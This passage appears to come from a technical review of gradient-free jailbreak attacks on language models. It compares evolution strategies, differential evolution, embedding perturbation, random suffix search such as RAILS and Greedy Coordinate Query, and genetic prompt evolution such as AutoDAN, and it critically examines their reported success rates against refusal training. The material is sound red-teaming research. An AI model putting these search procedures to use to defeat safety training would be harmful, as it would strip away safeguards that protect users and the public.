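$$z_i\sim \mu+\sigma\,\mathcal N(0,C)$$

where $\mu$ is the current center, $\sigma$ the overall step size, and $C$ a covariance matrix that sets how far the samples spread in each direction. One generation goes like this:

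1. Sample a population of candidates and score each one.
2. Rank them from best to worst.
3. Move the center to a weighted average of the better candidates.
4. Reshape $C$ so that the next samples spread further along directions that led to good candidates, and adjust $\sigma$.

The standard algorithm uses only the ranking, so the score can be a probability, a logarithm or a rating from 1 to 10, as long as better candidates score better. Learning the shape helps when progress requires changing several numbers together, but it takes a lot of computation in high dimensions because $C$ has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries for $d$ numbers.

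*Black-Box Tuning* gets around this with a random projection. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, looked for a soft prompt of 50 vectors that would help RoBERTa-large, an older language model, to classify text. At 1,024 numbers per vector, that is 51,200 numbers, and $C$ would have 1.3 billion entries. They searched for a vector $z$ of only 500 numbers and converted it into a prompt with

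$$p=Az+p_0$$

where $A$ is a random matrix that stays fixed and $p_0$ is a starting prompt. $C$ then has about 125,000 entries. With a population of 20 and a budget of 8,000 calls, the search runs for 400 generations.

The method can only find prompts in a random 500-dimensional subspace of the full space. Sun and colleagues expected this to be enough because earlier work had adapted RoBERTa to new tasks by tuning a few hundred parameters, reaching 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning. With a few labeled examples per class, their search beat hand-written prompts, gradient-based prompt tuning and fine-tuning of the whole model. The small search space may have helped, since it leaves less room to overfit so few examples.

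The result is at most suggestive evidence that this method can find misaligned behavior. Sun and colleagues were looking for useful behavior in a model without refusal training, and a search over 500 random directions may not reach the inputs that make a chat model misbehave. A successful soft prompt would also be harder to interpret than a text prompt, because it can carry far more information.

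### Differential evolution

Differential evolution also keeps a population, but it takes its steps from the differences between members. For each member $t$, it picks three others at random and computes

$$v=a+F(b-c)$$

where $F$ is a constant, usually between 0.5 and 1. Crossover then mixes $v$ with $t$. Each coordinate of the resulting trial comes from $v$ with a fixed probability and otherwise from $t$, and at least one must come from $v$. The trial replaces $t$ if it scores at least as well.

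Suppose the search minimizes the score $x^2+y^2$, with $F=0.5$, $t=(4,3)$, $a=(2,1)$, $b=(1,3)$ and $c=(3,1)$. The difference $b-c$ is $(-2,2)$, and adding half of it to $a$ gives $v=(1,2)$. If crossover takes the first coordinate from $v$ and the second from $t$, the trial is $(1,3)$. The trial scores 10 and $t$ scores 25, so the trial replaces $t$.

The steps are large while the population is spread out and shrink automatically as it gathers around a good region. Each member requires one query per generation. Because a trial competes only with the member it would replace, the search never loses its best candidate.

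Wang and Yu (*DeRAG*, 2025) cite the precedent of the one-pixel attack, in which Su and colleagues used differential evolution to fool image classifiers with minimal changes. A one-pixel change is described by only five numbers, two for position and three for color, so even a modest population can cover the space. The position coordinates are also whole numbers, which makes a gradient less useful.

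Little published work seems to apply differential evolution to misbehavior in language models. *DeRAG* comes close, but it attacks the search component of a system that retrieves documents for a language model to read. The attack appends up to five tokens to a user's question so that a chosen irrelevant passage rises in the ranking. Its score is the difference between this passage's similarity to the question and that of the lowest-ranked passage that would still be retrieved. Wang and Yu tested it on 100 questions and 1,000 documents from each of four datasets.

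On three of the datasets, the better version of their attack got the chosen passage into the top ten for 52 to 57 percent of questions, compared with 46 to 55 percent for a gradient-based attack and 12 to 15 percent for random suffixes. On the fourth, both attacks always succeeded, and random suffixes succeeded 76 percent of the time. In a separate test with a language model reading the retrieved passages, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 32 to 24 percent on one set of questions and from 78 to 67 percent on another. The system failed, but the model was answering from bad documents and had not gone against its training.

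These experiments also don't show that the "differential" part of the method helps. Tokens aren't continuous, so the method computes $v$ from the tokens' embeddings and then rounds it to the nearest token. In Wang and Yu's worked example, $v$ rounds back to the token $a$ it started from, so the difference $b-c$ had no effect and the step amounted to trying a random token. The random baseline doesn't resolve the question because it averaged only 20 to 44 iterations per question, compared with about 500 to 3,400 for differential evolution. A fairer test would run random replacement for the same number of iterations and keep its best result.

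### Searching a chat model's embeddings

*Embedding Poisoning* and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* both search the embeddings of an existing prompt in open chat models, the first to cause harmful answers and the second to prevent them.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, began by adding a number $\beta$ to a single coordinate of the embeddings in ten harmful questions and slowly increasing it. For small $\beta$, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused. For large $\beta$, it answered some other question or produced gibberish. For a range of values in between, some answers were harmful and on topic.

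Because the responses changed in a fairly regular order, a one-dimensional search was enough, without a population or an estimated gradient. The search changes only the words that carry the harmful meaning, along one randomly chosen coordinate. It doubles $\beta$ until the answers drift off topic, repeatedly halves the interval, and then tries evenly spaced values in what remains. If none works, it moves to another coordinate, up to a limit of 20.

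The search averaged a 96 percent success rate across 150 harmful requests and six open models. It needed 42 queries per request on average, ranging from 8 on Vicuna-13B to 167 on Gemma-7B. A gradient-based attack on soft prompts reached only 57 percent, but much of this gap probably comes from the score each method optimized rather than from the optimizer. The gradient attack was optimized to produce an agreeable opening, and its success rate on Llama-2-7B fell from nearly 100 to 74 percent once Yuan and colleagues judged the full answers. Their own search optimized scores from classifiers that read the full answer, but the same classifiers also counted its successes.

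Chance may also have contributed. The search sampled answers at temperature 1, which makes a model's output fairly random, and stopped at the first success. The average successful change to the embeddings was 0.22 on Vicuna-13B, compared with 21 without the randomness, and 0.12 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 2.7. When such small changes succeed only with random sampling, some of the harmful answers might have appeared without any change. Sampling answers to the original question equally often would show how many.

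Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, searched in the opposite direction. Their score $\Phi$ is the highest of 13 harm ratings that OpenAI's moderation service gives to the model's answer, and the search tries to lower it. They add normally distributed noise $U_i$ to all the prompt's embeddings $X$ and estimate

$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

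with $N=8$, where $\mu$ is now the size of the noise. They rescale the estimate to length 1, take a step against it and repeat until the rating falls below 0.1, for at most ten rounds.

Before the search, the moderation service flagged Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 218 of 2,000 adversarial prompts and Qwen3-14B's answers to 165. The search brought both counts to zero in one or two steps on average. It did the same for Phi-3.5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B, while Gemma 3 1B went from 278 to 59. On 210 harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, harm scores didn't rise for any model. In every case, the nearest tokens to the changed embeddings were still the original ones, so converting the embeddings back into tokens would restore the original prompt and remove the entire effect.

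The estimated gradient probably does not explain the results. The adversarial prompts average 142 tokens, or about 580,000 numbers on Llama 3.1 8B. With eight samples, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient should be about 0.004. The step has a length of only 1.3, compared with about 76 for each noise vector. Such a step is close to a small random change. Consistent with this, varying the number of samples from 1 to 32 made almost no difference on this model.

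Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to a broad region of safe answers near most of these prompts, which even a crude direction will reach. If so, a random step of the same length might also work with the same stopping rule. One of their comparison methods, RESTA, adds random noise to the embeddings and left 199 prompts flagged. But RESTA doesn't test whether random steps would work in this search, because it takes a majority vote over noisy copies instead of using the moderation score to choose among them.

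They also tried reversing the search to make answers more harmful, without success. Refusals all score close to zero, so the differences between samples were mostly noise. They take the failure as indirect evidence that safety training makes it hard for low-compute attacks to succeed near a refused prompt. Yuan and colleagues' results count against a broad version of this claim, because they obtained harmful answers from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, without random sampling by changing a single coordinate by 2.7 on average. Small random steps guided by a flat score didn't find such answers. The opening-probability score in *Zer0-Jack* still varies among refused inputs, which is probably why a similar estimator succeeded there.

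### When gradients are available anyway

Someone who can insert embeddings into a model usually has its weights, so they could compute gradients instead of searching without them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs full access to the parameters. In their scenario, the attacker distributes a tampered copy of the model whose code alters the embeddings while it runs. Saglam and Kalogerias' method works on open-weight models but not through ordinary chat services, and *Black-Box Tuning* assumes a service that takes vectors as input.

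The objection doesn't apply to images. Anyone can upload an image to a commercial multimodal model, and its pixels are close enough to continuous for these methods to work. The searcher still needs a graded score, and the *Zer0-Jack* attack depends on an interface that returns probabilities.

Even with full access to a model, a researcher might avoid gradients to save memory, because a backward pass has to store intermediate results from the forward pass. Chen, Wang and Wei's gradient-free attack on the 13B version of MiniGPT-4 needed 22 GB, compared with 31 GB for the gradient attack. On the 70B version, the gradient-free attack took 63 GB, which fits on one large graphics card, while the gradient attack ran out of memory. This helps a researcher with a single card, but a better-funded one can add a second and get exact gradients. Another advantage of forward passes is that standard software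 for serving models can run many of them at once.

A second reason is that some scores, such as a moderation rating of a finished answer, have no derivative. This matters less than it seems, because Geisler and colleagues' judge-based loss uses the rating only to weight a log-probability, so the loss still has a gradient. Both their method and the zeroth-order estimate are forms of REINFORCE, but a zeroth-order search adds noise to the input and needs more queries as the number of input dimensions grows. Geisler and colleagues instead rely on the randomness of the model's own answers and use a backward pass to work out how the input should change. When the weights are available, their approach should usually need fewer queries.

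Gradient-free search has a clearer advantage when part of the system isn't a neural network. Wang and Yu also attacked BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by matching keywords and has no embeddings to differentiate. Differential evolution got the chosen passage into the top ten for 81 to 99 percent of questions. An earlier black-box attack did about as well or better by that measure, at 96 to 99 percent. But it got the passage into first place for only 1 to 7 percent of questions, compared with 25 to 71 percent for differential evolution.

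## Random local search over tokens

A search that tries random token replacements and keeps the best loses less by ignoring the gradient than it would on images. A gradient describes the effect of small changes well, and changes to an image can be made as small as needed, but changing a token replaces one fixed embedding with another.

### Why token gradients mislead

For a swap from one token to another, let $\Delta=w_{\text{new}}-w_{\text{old}}$ be the jump between their embeddings. The loss after the swap is

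$$\mathcal{L}(w_{\text{old}}+\Delta)=\mathcal{L}(w_{\text{old}})+g\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta+\dots$$

where $H$ again contains the second derivatives. GCG predicts the change from $g\cdot\Delta$ alone. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks with Diversity Guidance* (2024) traces this approximation back through AutoPrompt to HotFlip, an earlier attack on text classifiers. The terms it leaves out grow with the length of the jump, which GCG can't shorten because the vocabulary fixes it.

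The ranking also tends to favor long jumps, where the prediction is least reliable. The predicted change equals $|g||\Delta|\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the jump and the gradient. A token can therefore rank high because it lies in the right direction or because it is far away. *TAO-Attack* (2026) tries to correct this by ranking on direction first.

Suppose the gradient has length 1 and curvature adds a quarter of the squared distance to the loss. A token at distance 1, directly downhill, has a predicted change of −1 and a true change of −0.75. Another token, at distance 3 and 60 degrees from the downhill direction, has a predicted change of −1.5, so GCG ranks it higher. But curvature adds 2.25, so the loss rises by 0.75.

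*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) notes that with accurate gradients, GCG could take the top-ranked token and skip the trial runs. It likens the inaccurate gradient to one from a different model, and adapts corrections that researchers had developed for attacking one image classifier with another's gradients. A version of GCG with one of these corrections had the lowest average loss among the 33 published methods compared in *Claudini*, 3.23 against 4.43 for plain GCG.

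The gradient may also be better at showing where to make a change than which token to insert. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) followed GCG for 1,000 steps and found that the winning swaps usually replaced tokens whose own gradient value was positive. Its method changes only those positions. This saves work, but in *Claudini* the method's average loss was 5.18, higher than GCG's.

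### A handwritten template and a random suffix

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) dropped the gradient in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They placed each harmful request in a long handwritten template and appended a 25-token suffix. Their search changes a few neighboring tokens at a random place in the suffix and keeps the change if it makes "Sure" more likely as the first token of the answer. It runs for up to 10,000 iterations, with up to ten restarts.

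The template compensates for the breadth of this one-token target by listing rules for the model to follow, forbidding common refusal phrases, and setting out the structure of the whole answer. The suffix then only has to get the model to begin that answer. Andriushchenko and colleagues refined the rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and adapted the template to some of the other models.

They also used what they call self-transfer, in which the search on a difficult request starts from a suffix that worked on an easier one. The table gives their success rates on 50 requests, counting only answers that GPT-4 rated 10 out of 10 for harm.

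| Model | Template alone | Template and search | Template, search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72% | not reported | 100% |

The search clearly matters on the Llama models, where the template alone never worked. On other models, the template accounted for most of the success. It succeeded on every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo without search. On R2D2, which its developers had trained to resist GCG, the attack succeeded on only 12 percent of requests, even with search and self-transfer. A different template, which included an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate, reached 90 percent alone and 100 percent with search.

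A later experiment also suggests that the template matters more than the search. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) tested eight published ways of strengthening a suffix attack on Gemma 3 12B, using a variant of GCG for the search, and measured how well the resulting suffixes worked on 100 other harmful requests. This template ranked first, with every one of its suffixes scoring above 60 percent, and they attribute that success mainly to the template.

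Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, removed the template and the request. They searched for tokens that make the model begin its reply with an agreeable opening that names the harmful task. The search starts from 100 exclamation marks and visits the positions in order, trying five random tokens at each and keeping the best if it lowers the loss. It succeeded for 52 percent of 50 such openings on Gemma-7B, 62 percent on Llama-2-7B, 64 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and 90 percent on Mistral-7B.

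Random search can therefore work without a template, but it needs a larger budget. Successful runs took between 18,000 and 49,000 evaluations on average, depending on the model. The success rates are also generous, because a judge read answers from throughout each search and counted the best one, which gave every target many chances to succeed. The target opening also partly served as a request, since it specified what the model should write about.

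### Querying the target in place of its gradient

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, replaced the gradient in GCG with a second, local model, called a proxy model. The proxy builds the shortlist, and the target only has to score the finalists. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Query, works like this:

1. Keep a list of the 128 best prompts found so far, and take the best one not yet explored.
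2. Make 8,192 copies of it, each with one random token changed, and compute the loss of each on the proxy model.
3. Send the 32 best copies to the target and compute their true loss.
4. Add a copy to the list if it beats the list's worst member, and repeat.

The method made GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct produce exact harmful strings, with Mistral 7B as the proxy. It succeeded for 80 percent of 574 strings at no more than 10 cents each, and for 86 percent at 20 cents. Mistral 7B had no refusal training, so a prompt that worked on it would reveal little about GPT-3.5, but the proxy only had to rank candidates in roughly the right order.

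The attack still works better when the proxy closely matches the target. Hayase and colleagues attacked Vicuna-7B and succeeded for 79 percent of strings when the proxy was Vicuna-7B itself, but for only 39 percent when it was Vicuna-13B. Prompts that plain GCG had optimized on the 13B model, with no queries to the target, never worked.

The method also depends heavily on its starting point. The search on GPT-3.5 began with a prompt that repeated the target string as many times as would fit, which already produced the string in 28 percent of cases. When Hayase and colleagues started from random tokens instead, only two of the first 20 strings succeeded. Repeating a harmful string from the prompt is also a milder failure than writing harmful content of the model's own.

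They describe the gradient in GCG as "a rather weak signal" and test a version that uses neither a gradient nor a proxy. This version first tries one random replacement at every position, then concentrates on the position where the loss fell most. On Vicuna-7B, it was about 30 percent more query-efficient than the original GCG. The same procedure with gradients was about twice as query-efficient as GCG, which suggests that the gradient still reduced the number of queries by roughly a third compared with the gradient-free version.

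Both this method and random search with a template need a numeric loss, and a company can stop providing one. Hayase and colleagues reconstructed the loss on GPT-3.5 by raising the probability of chosen tokens and correcting for the change. In March 2024, OpenAI changed its interface, and this stopped working. The reported probabilities also varied slightly between identical queries. This variation was small compared with the differences between candidates, but about one in ten successful prompts failed on a second try.

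### How RAILS works

In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) aim to jailbreak models without gradients, templates or proxy models. Their method, RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), appends a suffix to the plain request and requires score access to whichever model it optimizes against.

1. Make 1,024 copies of the current suffix, each with a random token change.
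2. Compute the loss of each copy and save all of them in a history.
3. Make the copy with the lowest loss the new current suffix.
4. Repeat for 400 to 600 iterations.
5. Select 100 suffixes from the history and let the model answer the request with each of them. Keep up to 20 whose answers a judge flags as harmful.
6. Use these for the final attack, which a second judge scores.

The first four steps are GCG without the gradient. RAILS adds a new loss in step 2 and a new way of choosing the final suffix in steps 5 and 6.

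The usual loss averages over the tokens of the target opening, scoring each token as if the model had already written the ones before it. The average can therefore be low even when the first token is very unlikely. Suppose that, with one suffix, the model gives the first token of a ten-token opening a probability of 1 percent and each of the others 99 percent. With a second suffix, every token has a probability of 60 percent. The average loss is 0.47 for the first suffix and 0.51 for the second, so the search keeps the first. But if the model always writes its most likely token, it will write the entire opening with the second suffix, whereas with the first it may begin with a refusal.

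The new loss counts a token's probability only if the model would have written all the earlier ones itself:

$$\ell_k=\begin{cases}-\log p(x^\star_k\mid x,\,x^\star_{1:k-1}) & \text{if the model's top choices match } x^\star_1,\dots,x^\star_{k-1}\\[2pt] C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $x^\star_k$ is the $k$-th token of the opening, and the penalty $C$ is 100. RAILS gives this loss a weight of 0.9 and the usual loss a weight of 0.1. If the new loss is also an average over tokens, the first suffix in the example scores about 81 and the second still scores 0.51. The search therefore works on the opening from left to right, and gains far more from getting the next token right than from improving any later one. The usual loss still provides some guidance from the later tokens.

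RAILS selects 100 candidate suffixes instead of relying on the one with the lowest loss, because a model can write the whole opening and still refuse. A run of 600 iterations records more than 600,000 suffixes, and those with the lowest losses tend to be near-copies that fail together. RAILS therefore takes 50 candidates from the lowest losses and the other 50 from randomly chosen iterations, using the best suffix from each. This mixture raised the success rate in validation from about 78 to 86 percent.

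With these additions, RAILS succeeded on 90 percent of requests to Llama-2-7B, 93 percent to Llama-3-8B, and all requests to Vicuna-7B, Qwen-7B and Baichuan2-7B. Less resistant models required fewer iterations, with the first success coming after an average of 12 on Vicuna, compared with 173 on Llama 2. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 41 requests, in which each request would count for about 2.4 points.

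### Where the gain comes from

GCG's published success rate on Llama 2 was 44 percent, less than half that of RAILS. To find out why, Nurlanov and colleagues gave both methods a 20-token suffix and 250,000 evaluations on Llama-2-7B, and removed parts of RAILS in turn.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG | 45 ± 5% |
| Bare random search, one final suffix | 42 ± 4% |
| RAILS without the new loss | 77 ± 1% |
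| RAILS with one final attempt | 78 ± 3% |
| Full RAILS | 80 ± 2% |

The bare search matched GCG to within the margin of error, so the gradient made no measurable difference here. Removing the new loss reduced the 38-point gain by only three points, and allowing one final attempt instead of 20 reduced it by only two. Most of the gain must therefore come from the selection of candidates from the history and the judge that filters them.

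The phrase "one final attempt" is misleading because of the judge's role in filtering. In a direct attack, the target itself answers during filtering, so by the time RAILS makes its one attempt on Llama 2, it has already tried up to 100 suffixes on that model and used the judge to identify which ones worked. If each suffix had an independent 1.5 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed 78 percent of the time. The real suffixes are not independent, but even modest variety among them would raise the chance that at least one works.

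Nurlanov and colleagues didn't apply the same filter to GCG. A standard GCG run also evaluates about a quarter of a million suffixes, and a tester could save them, choose 100 and pass those to a judge. With that filter, GCG might well reach 80 percent too. The paper concludes that closing the gap between the proxy objective and real harm matters more than access to gradients. The experiment supports this for random search, but without a filtered version of GCG it can't show that RAILS is the better search method.

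The comparison with Andriushchenko and colleagues' method is fairer because that method also uses a judge during the attack. RAILS did better on four of the five models, including Llama 2 (90 versus 82 percent), and slightly worse on Llama 3 (93 versus 95 percent). The figures for the older method came from earlier publications, so the conditions may have differed. Still, the results are good evidence that random search with a judge can work without a handwritten template.

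Nurlanov and colleagues also read through the successful suffixes and found fragments of familiar jailbreak techniques, such as role-play, code and new formatting instructions. The search can find some of these techniques by chance, which may be part of why it doesn't need a template. But the suffixes are mostly jumbled words, and a reader can easily see a technique in them that had no effect on the model.

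### What the gradient is still worth

The cleanest way to test how much the gradient helps a search algorithm is to replace it with random numbers and keep the rest of the algorithm the same. Ciosek and colleagues' experiment did not include this test, but Ben-Tov and Sharif ran one as part of a comparison of 14 methods on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B. They gave every method the same computing budget, about that of one original GCG run, and ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached on 15 harmful requests.

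GCG had an average rank of about 4.5. PAL, a variant of GCG that samples its candidates slightly differently, averaged about 3, and RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, averaged about 5. Differences of less than 1.48 ranks were not statistically significant, so RAL was not significantly different from GCG but was significantly worse than PAL. The gradient therefore helped when everything else was equal, but a small change to GCG's sampling could make up for its absence. Ranking the methods by jailbreak success gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90.

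Random search did much worse in *Claudini*, where each method had to make a model output ten random tokens using only a 15-token suffix and no request. GCG's average loss across five models was 4.43, compared with 13.01 for RAILS and 12.33 for Andriushchenko and colleagues' search. The test used no judges or templates and did not focus on the first token, so it measured only how well each method lowers the loss.

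The two results probably differ because of their targets. An agreeable opening is natural for a chat model, and many suffixes make it more likely, so random changes often help. Ten random tokens have no meaning that a suffix could hint at, so useful changes are presumably much rarer, and even a weak filter saves many trials. Testers lose little by doing without the gradient for jailbreaks, but this probably won't hold when the target behavior is very specific or unnatural for the model.

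### Searching several models with different tokenizers

Gradient-free search has a clear advantage when the goal is a suffix that works on several models, because models divide text into tokens differently. Only 11 percent of the first Qwen model's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens also appears in Llama 2's. GCG's gradient assigns a value to each token in one model's vocabulary at each token position in the text. If two models have different tokenizers, their gradients cover different tokens and positions, so GCG can't simply add the values.

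RAILS needs only a loss from each model. It changes the suffix, converts it to ordinary text, lets each model divide that text in its own way, and adds up the losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ens}}(s)=\sum_j w_j\,\mathcal{L}_j\big(\text{tokenize}_j(s)\big)$$

The weights $w_j$ change during the search so that models that still refuse count for more. Nurlanov and colleagues then tried up to 20 of the resulting suffixes on closed models not used in the search. The table shows the success rates for different sets of source models.

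| Models used in the search | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini Pro 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna | 70.7% | 12.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 2, Qwen | 78.0% | 14.6% | 46.3% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |
| GCG, for comparison | 53.5% | 19.5% | 12.5% |

In the headline comparison, RAILS scores 82.9 percent against GCG's 53.5 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22.0 against 19.5 on GPT-4 Turbo, and 51.2 against 12.5 on Gemini Pro. But no single set of source models produced all three RAILS figures. The set that did best on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro reached only 12.2 percent on GPT-4 Turbo, below GCG. The best RAILS result on GPT-4 Turbo beats GCG by only about one request out of 41. The leads on the other two models are large, but the judge filter and the 20 attempts may again account for part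 of them.

Nurlanov and colleagues credit the mixture of tokenizers for the transfer, and the table partly supports this. Adding Vicuna, which shares Llama 2's tokenizer, barely changed the results, while adding Qwen raised the rate on Gemini Pro by 15 points. But Qwen also comes from a different developer and has different training data, and either difference could explain the gain. Llama 2 alone already beat GCG on two of the three closed models, so the mixture can't fully explain the transfer.

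Their other evidence is that different tokenizers split the suffixes from multi-model searches more consistently, sharing 84 percent of tokens compared with 81 percent for single-model searches. About four fifths of this small difference comes from comparisons involving Baichuan2, which was neither a source model in the table nor a closed target. The difference therefore does little to explain why the suffixes worked on GPT and Gemini.

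Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the source model, but those of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro. Nurlanov and colleagues suggest that long suffixes can exploit quirks of the source model that other models lack. Longer suffixes don't always work better on the source model either. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests on Gemma-7B, with a template and only 1,000 iterations, about 25 tokens worked best. Suffixes of 60 tokens often made the model begin its response with "Sure" and then answer an unrelated request.

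RAILS appeared in January 2026, but every model in its experiments dates from 2023 or 2024. The closed targets are the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini Pro 1.5 from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo, the more capable of the two GPT models, and Gemini Pro 1.5, the newest closed target, were harder to attack than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the high success rates may not carry over to current systems. Ben-Tov and Sharif's results on Gemma 4 show that random search still performs about as well as GCG on a 2026 model, but those results are average ranks, which don't measure how often either method succeeds.

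## Evolving populations of prompts

Random local search works on one suffix at a time, so it combines two useful changes only if it happens to make both to the same suffix. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and can combine parts of different ones. Because the search never computes a derivative, it can change a prompt in any way that produces new text, from swapping tokens to having a second language model rewrite the prompt.

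This freedom makes the results harder to interpret. Many evolutionary searches start from jailbreaks that people wrote, or use a rewriting model that can already apply common jailbreak techniques, and either could succeed without any evolution.

### One generation

Suppose a tester wants a chat model to explain in rhyme how bread rises. Each candidate prompt has a role, an instruction, and then the same fixed request to explain how bread rises. A prompt's score is the number of rhyming lines in the first ten lines of the answer. The scores in this example are invented.

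| Prompt | Role | Instruction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | You are a sailor. | Be brief. | 1 |
| B | You are a baker. | End each line with a matching sound. | 6 |
| C | You are a poet. | Use plain words. | 3 |
| D | You are a lawyer. | Give full detail. | 0 |

One generation goes like this:

1. Copy the best prompt, B, into the next generation unchanged. This is known as elitism, and it keeps the search from losing its best candidate.
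2. Select parents, favoring high scores. If the chance of selection is proportional to the score, B has a 60 percent chance, C 30 percent, A 10 percent and D none.
3. Cross the parents over. B and C produce one child with the poet's role and the matching-sound instruction, and another with the baker's role and the plain-words instruction.
4. Mutate some of the children, for example by changing "poet" to "songwriter".
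5. Score the children. The first might get 9 and the second 0, in which case the second will leave no descendants.

Crossover helped here because the role and the instruction each contributed on their own. When two parts of a prompt work only in combination, crossover mostly breaks up good prompts.

### Evolving raw tokens

The genetic algorithm of Lapid and colleagues, which scores answers by their similarity to a target text, applies this scheme to suffixes made of tokens. Anifer, Kembu and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *GAS-Leak-LLM*, with a population of ten suffixes and 100 generations. To choose a parent, they draw two or three suffixes at random and take the best. With two draws, the top suffix wins a fifth of these tournaments and the bottom one never wins. Crossover cuts both parents at a random position $c$ and joins the pieces:

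$$(t_1,\dots,t_L),\;(w_1,\dots,w_L)\;\longrightarrow\;(t_1,\dots,t_c,\,w_{c+1},\dots,w_L)$$

A mutation replaces one random token with another. Each answer is scored by how much more it resembles a harmful target text than a refusal, and any answer with a refusal phrase gets −1. The scores are averaged over 20 requests.

Anifer and colleagues compared two ways of creating the first population: stringing random tokens together, and having a language model write sentences that contain randomly chosen common English words. On Llama 3.2 3B, the success rate was 6 percent without a suffix, 12 percent with suffixes evolved from random tokens, and 20 percent with suffixes evolved from sentences. On Qwen 2.5 3B, it was already 93 percent without a suffix, and the evolved suffixes lowered it slightly. Anifer and colleagues describe this Qwen model as a base version without instruction training, so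 the search had little resistance to overcome.

Evolution may have contributed little to the Llama result. Anifer and colleagues compare the final suffixes with no suffix, but not with the first generation of suffixes, so adding any sentence might explain part of the gain. The score used for selection was also noisy. At a baseline success rate of 6 percent, a suffix with no effect averages 1.2 successes in 20 requests and one that doubles the rate averages 2.4, so chance can easily reverse their order.

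### Evolving sentences that people wrote

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a human-written jailbreak. The name refers to "Do Anything Now", a family of prompts that users shared online to get chatbots to play a character without restrictions. A language model rewrites one such prompt many times to produce the first population. As in GCG, each prompt's score is the probability that the target model's reply opens agreeably, so the method needs access to these probabilities but not to gradients.

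The search alternates between words and sentences:

1. Give each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, and average this with the word's score from the previous round.
2. Put the highest-scoring words into other prompts in place of their near-synonyms.
3. Carry the best prompts over unchanged, and select parents for the remaining places.
4. Cross the parents over by exchanging whole sentences at several points.
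5. Mutate some of the results by having the language model rewrite them.

The search stops when the model's answer contains no refusal phrases, or when it runs out of rounds.

Selection in step 3 strongly favors the leader. With a score $S_i$ for each prompt, the chance of selecting prompt $i$ is

$$P_i=\frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}=\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

The second form follows because $S_i$ is the logarithm of $p_i$, the probability of the target opening. If one prompt gives the opening a probability of 1 percent and 19 others each give it 0.01 percent, the search selects the first one 84 percent of the time.

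Liu and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time and measured the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Human-written prompt, no search | 2% |
| Genetic algorithm starting from a plain instruction to answer everything | 27% |
| Same, starting from the human-written prompt | 42% |
| Same, with a language model making the mutations | 56% |
| Same, with the word-level search | 61% |
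| GCG, for comparison | 45% |

The human-written prompt almost never worked by itself, so the search contributed more here than the seed did. The seed added about 14 points, the rewriting model another 15, and the word-level search 5. But the search got many attempts at each request, and the human-written prompt got only one.

A further test suggests that the search did more than make repeated attempts. Liu and colleagues took the prompt evolved for each request and tried it on the next 20 requests without further search. It succeeded 28 percent of the time on Llama 2, compared with 2 percent for the human-written prompt, and 81 percent of the time on Vicuna-7B, compared with 34 percent. Lucky attempts at one request wouldn't carry over this well to others, so the search had found prompts that were better in general. It is less clear whether the search needed crossover to find them. Rewriting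 the original prompt many times and keeping the best version might have done as well, but the published comparisons don't include that method.

The method did poorly on Llama 2 when the model had a strong system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). Liu and colleagues compare this to a vanishing gradient. Presumably all the candidates made the opening so unlikely that their scores gave little basis for choosing among them.

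### When a language model makes the changes

*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses a language model for nearly all of the rewriting. The system keeps a population of 24 prompts and needs only text output from the target. In each generation, it picks from a library of 58 jailbreak strategies, favoring those that have worked before, and Mistral-7B uses them to rewrite the parent prompts. Mistral also performs crossover by merging the techniques of two or three parents, and it discards children it predicts will fail. The search stops when another model, Qwen3-8B, classifies one of the target's answers as harmful.

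*REPRO* reports a 100 percent success rate on all 36 models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Query logs are available for 211 of the searches, and the median search among these used 24 queries. The first population has 24 prompts, so more than half of these searches ended before the first mutation or crossover.

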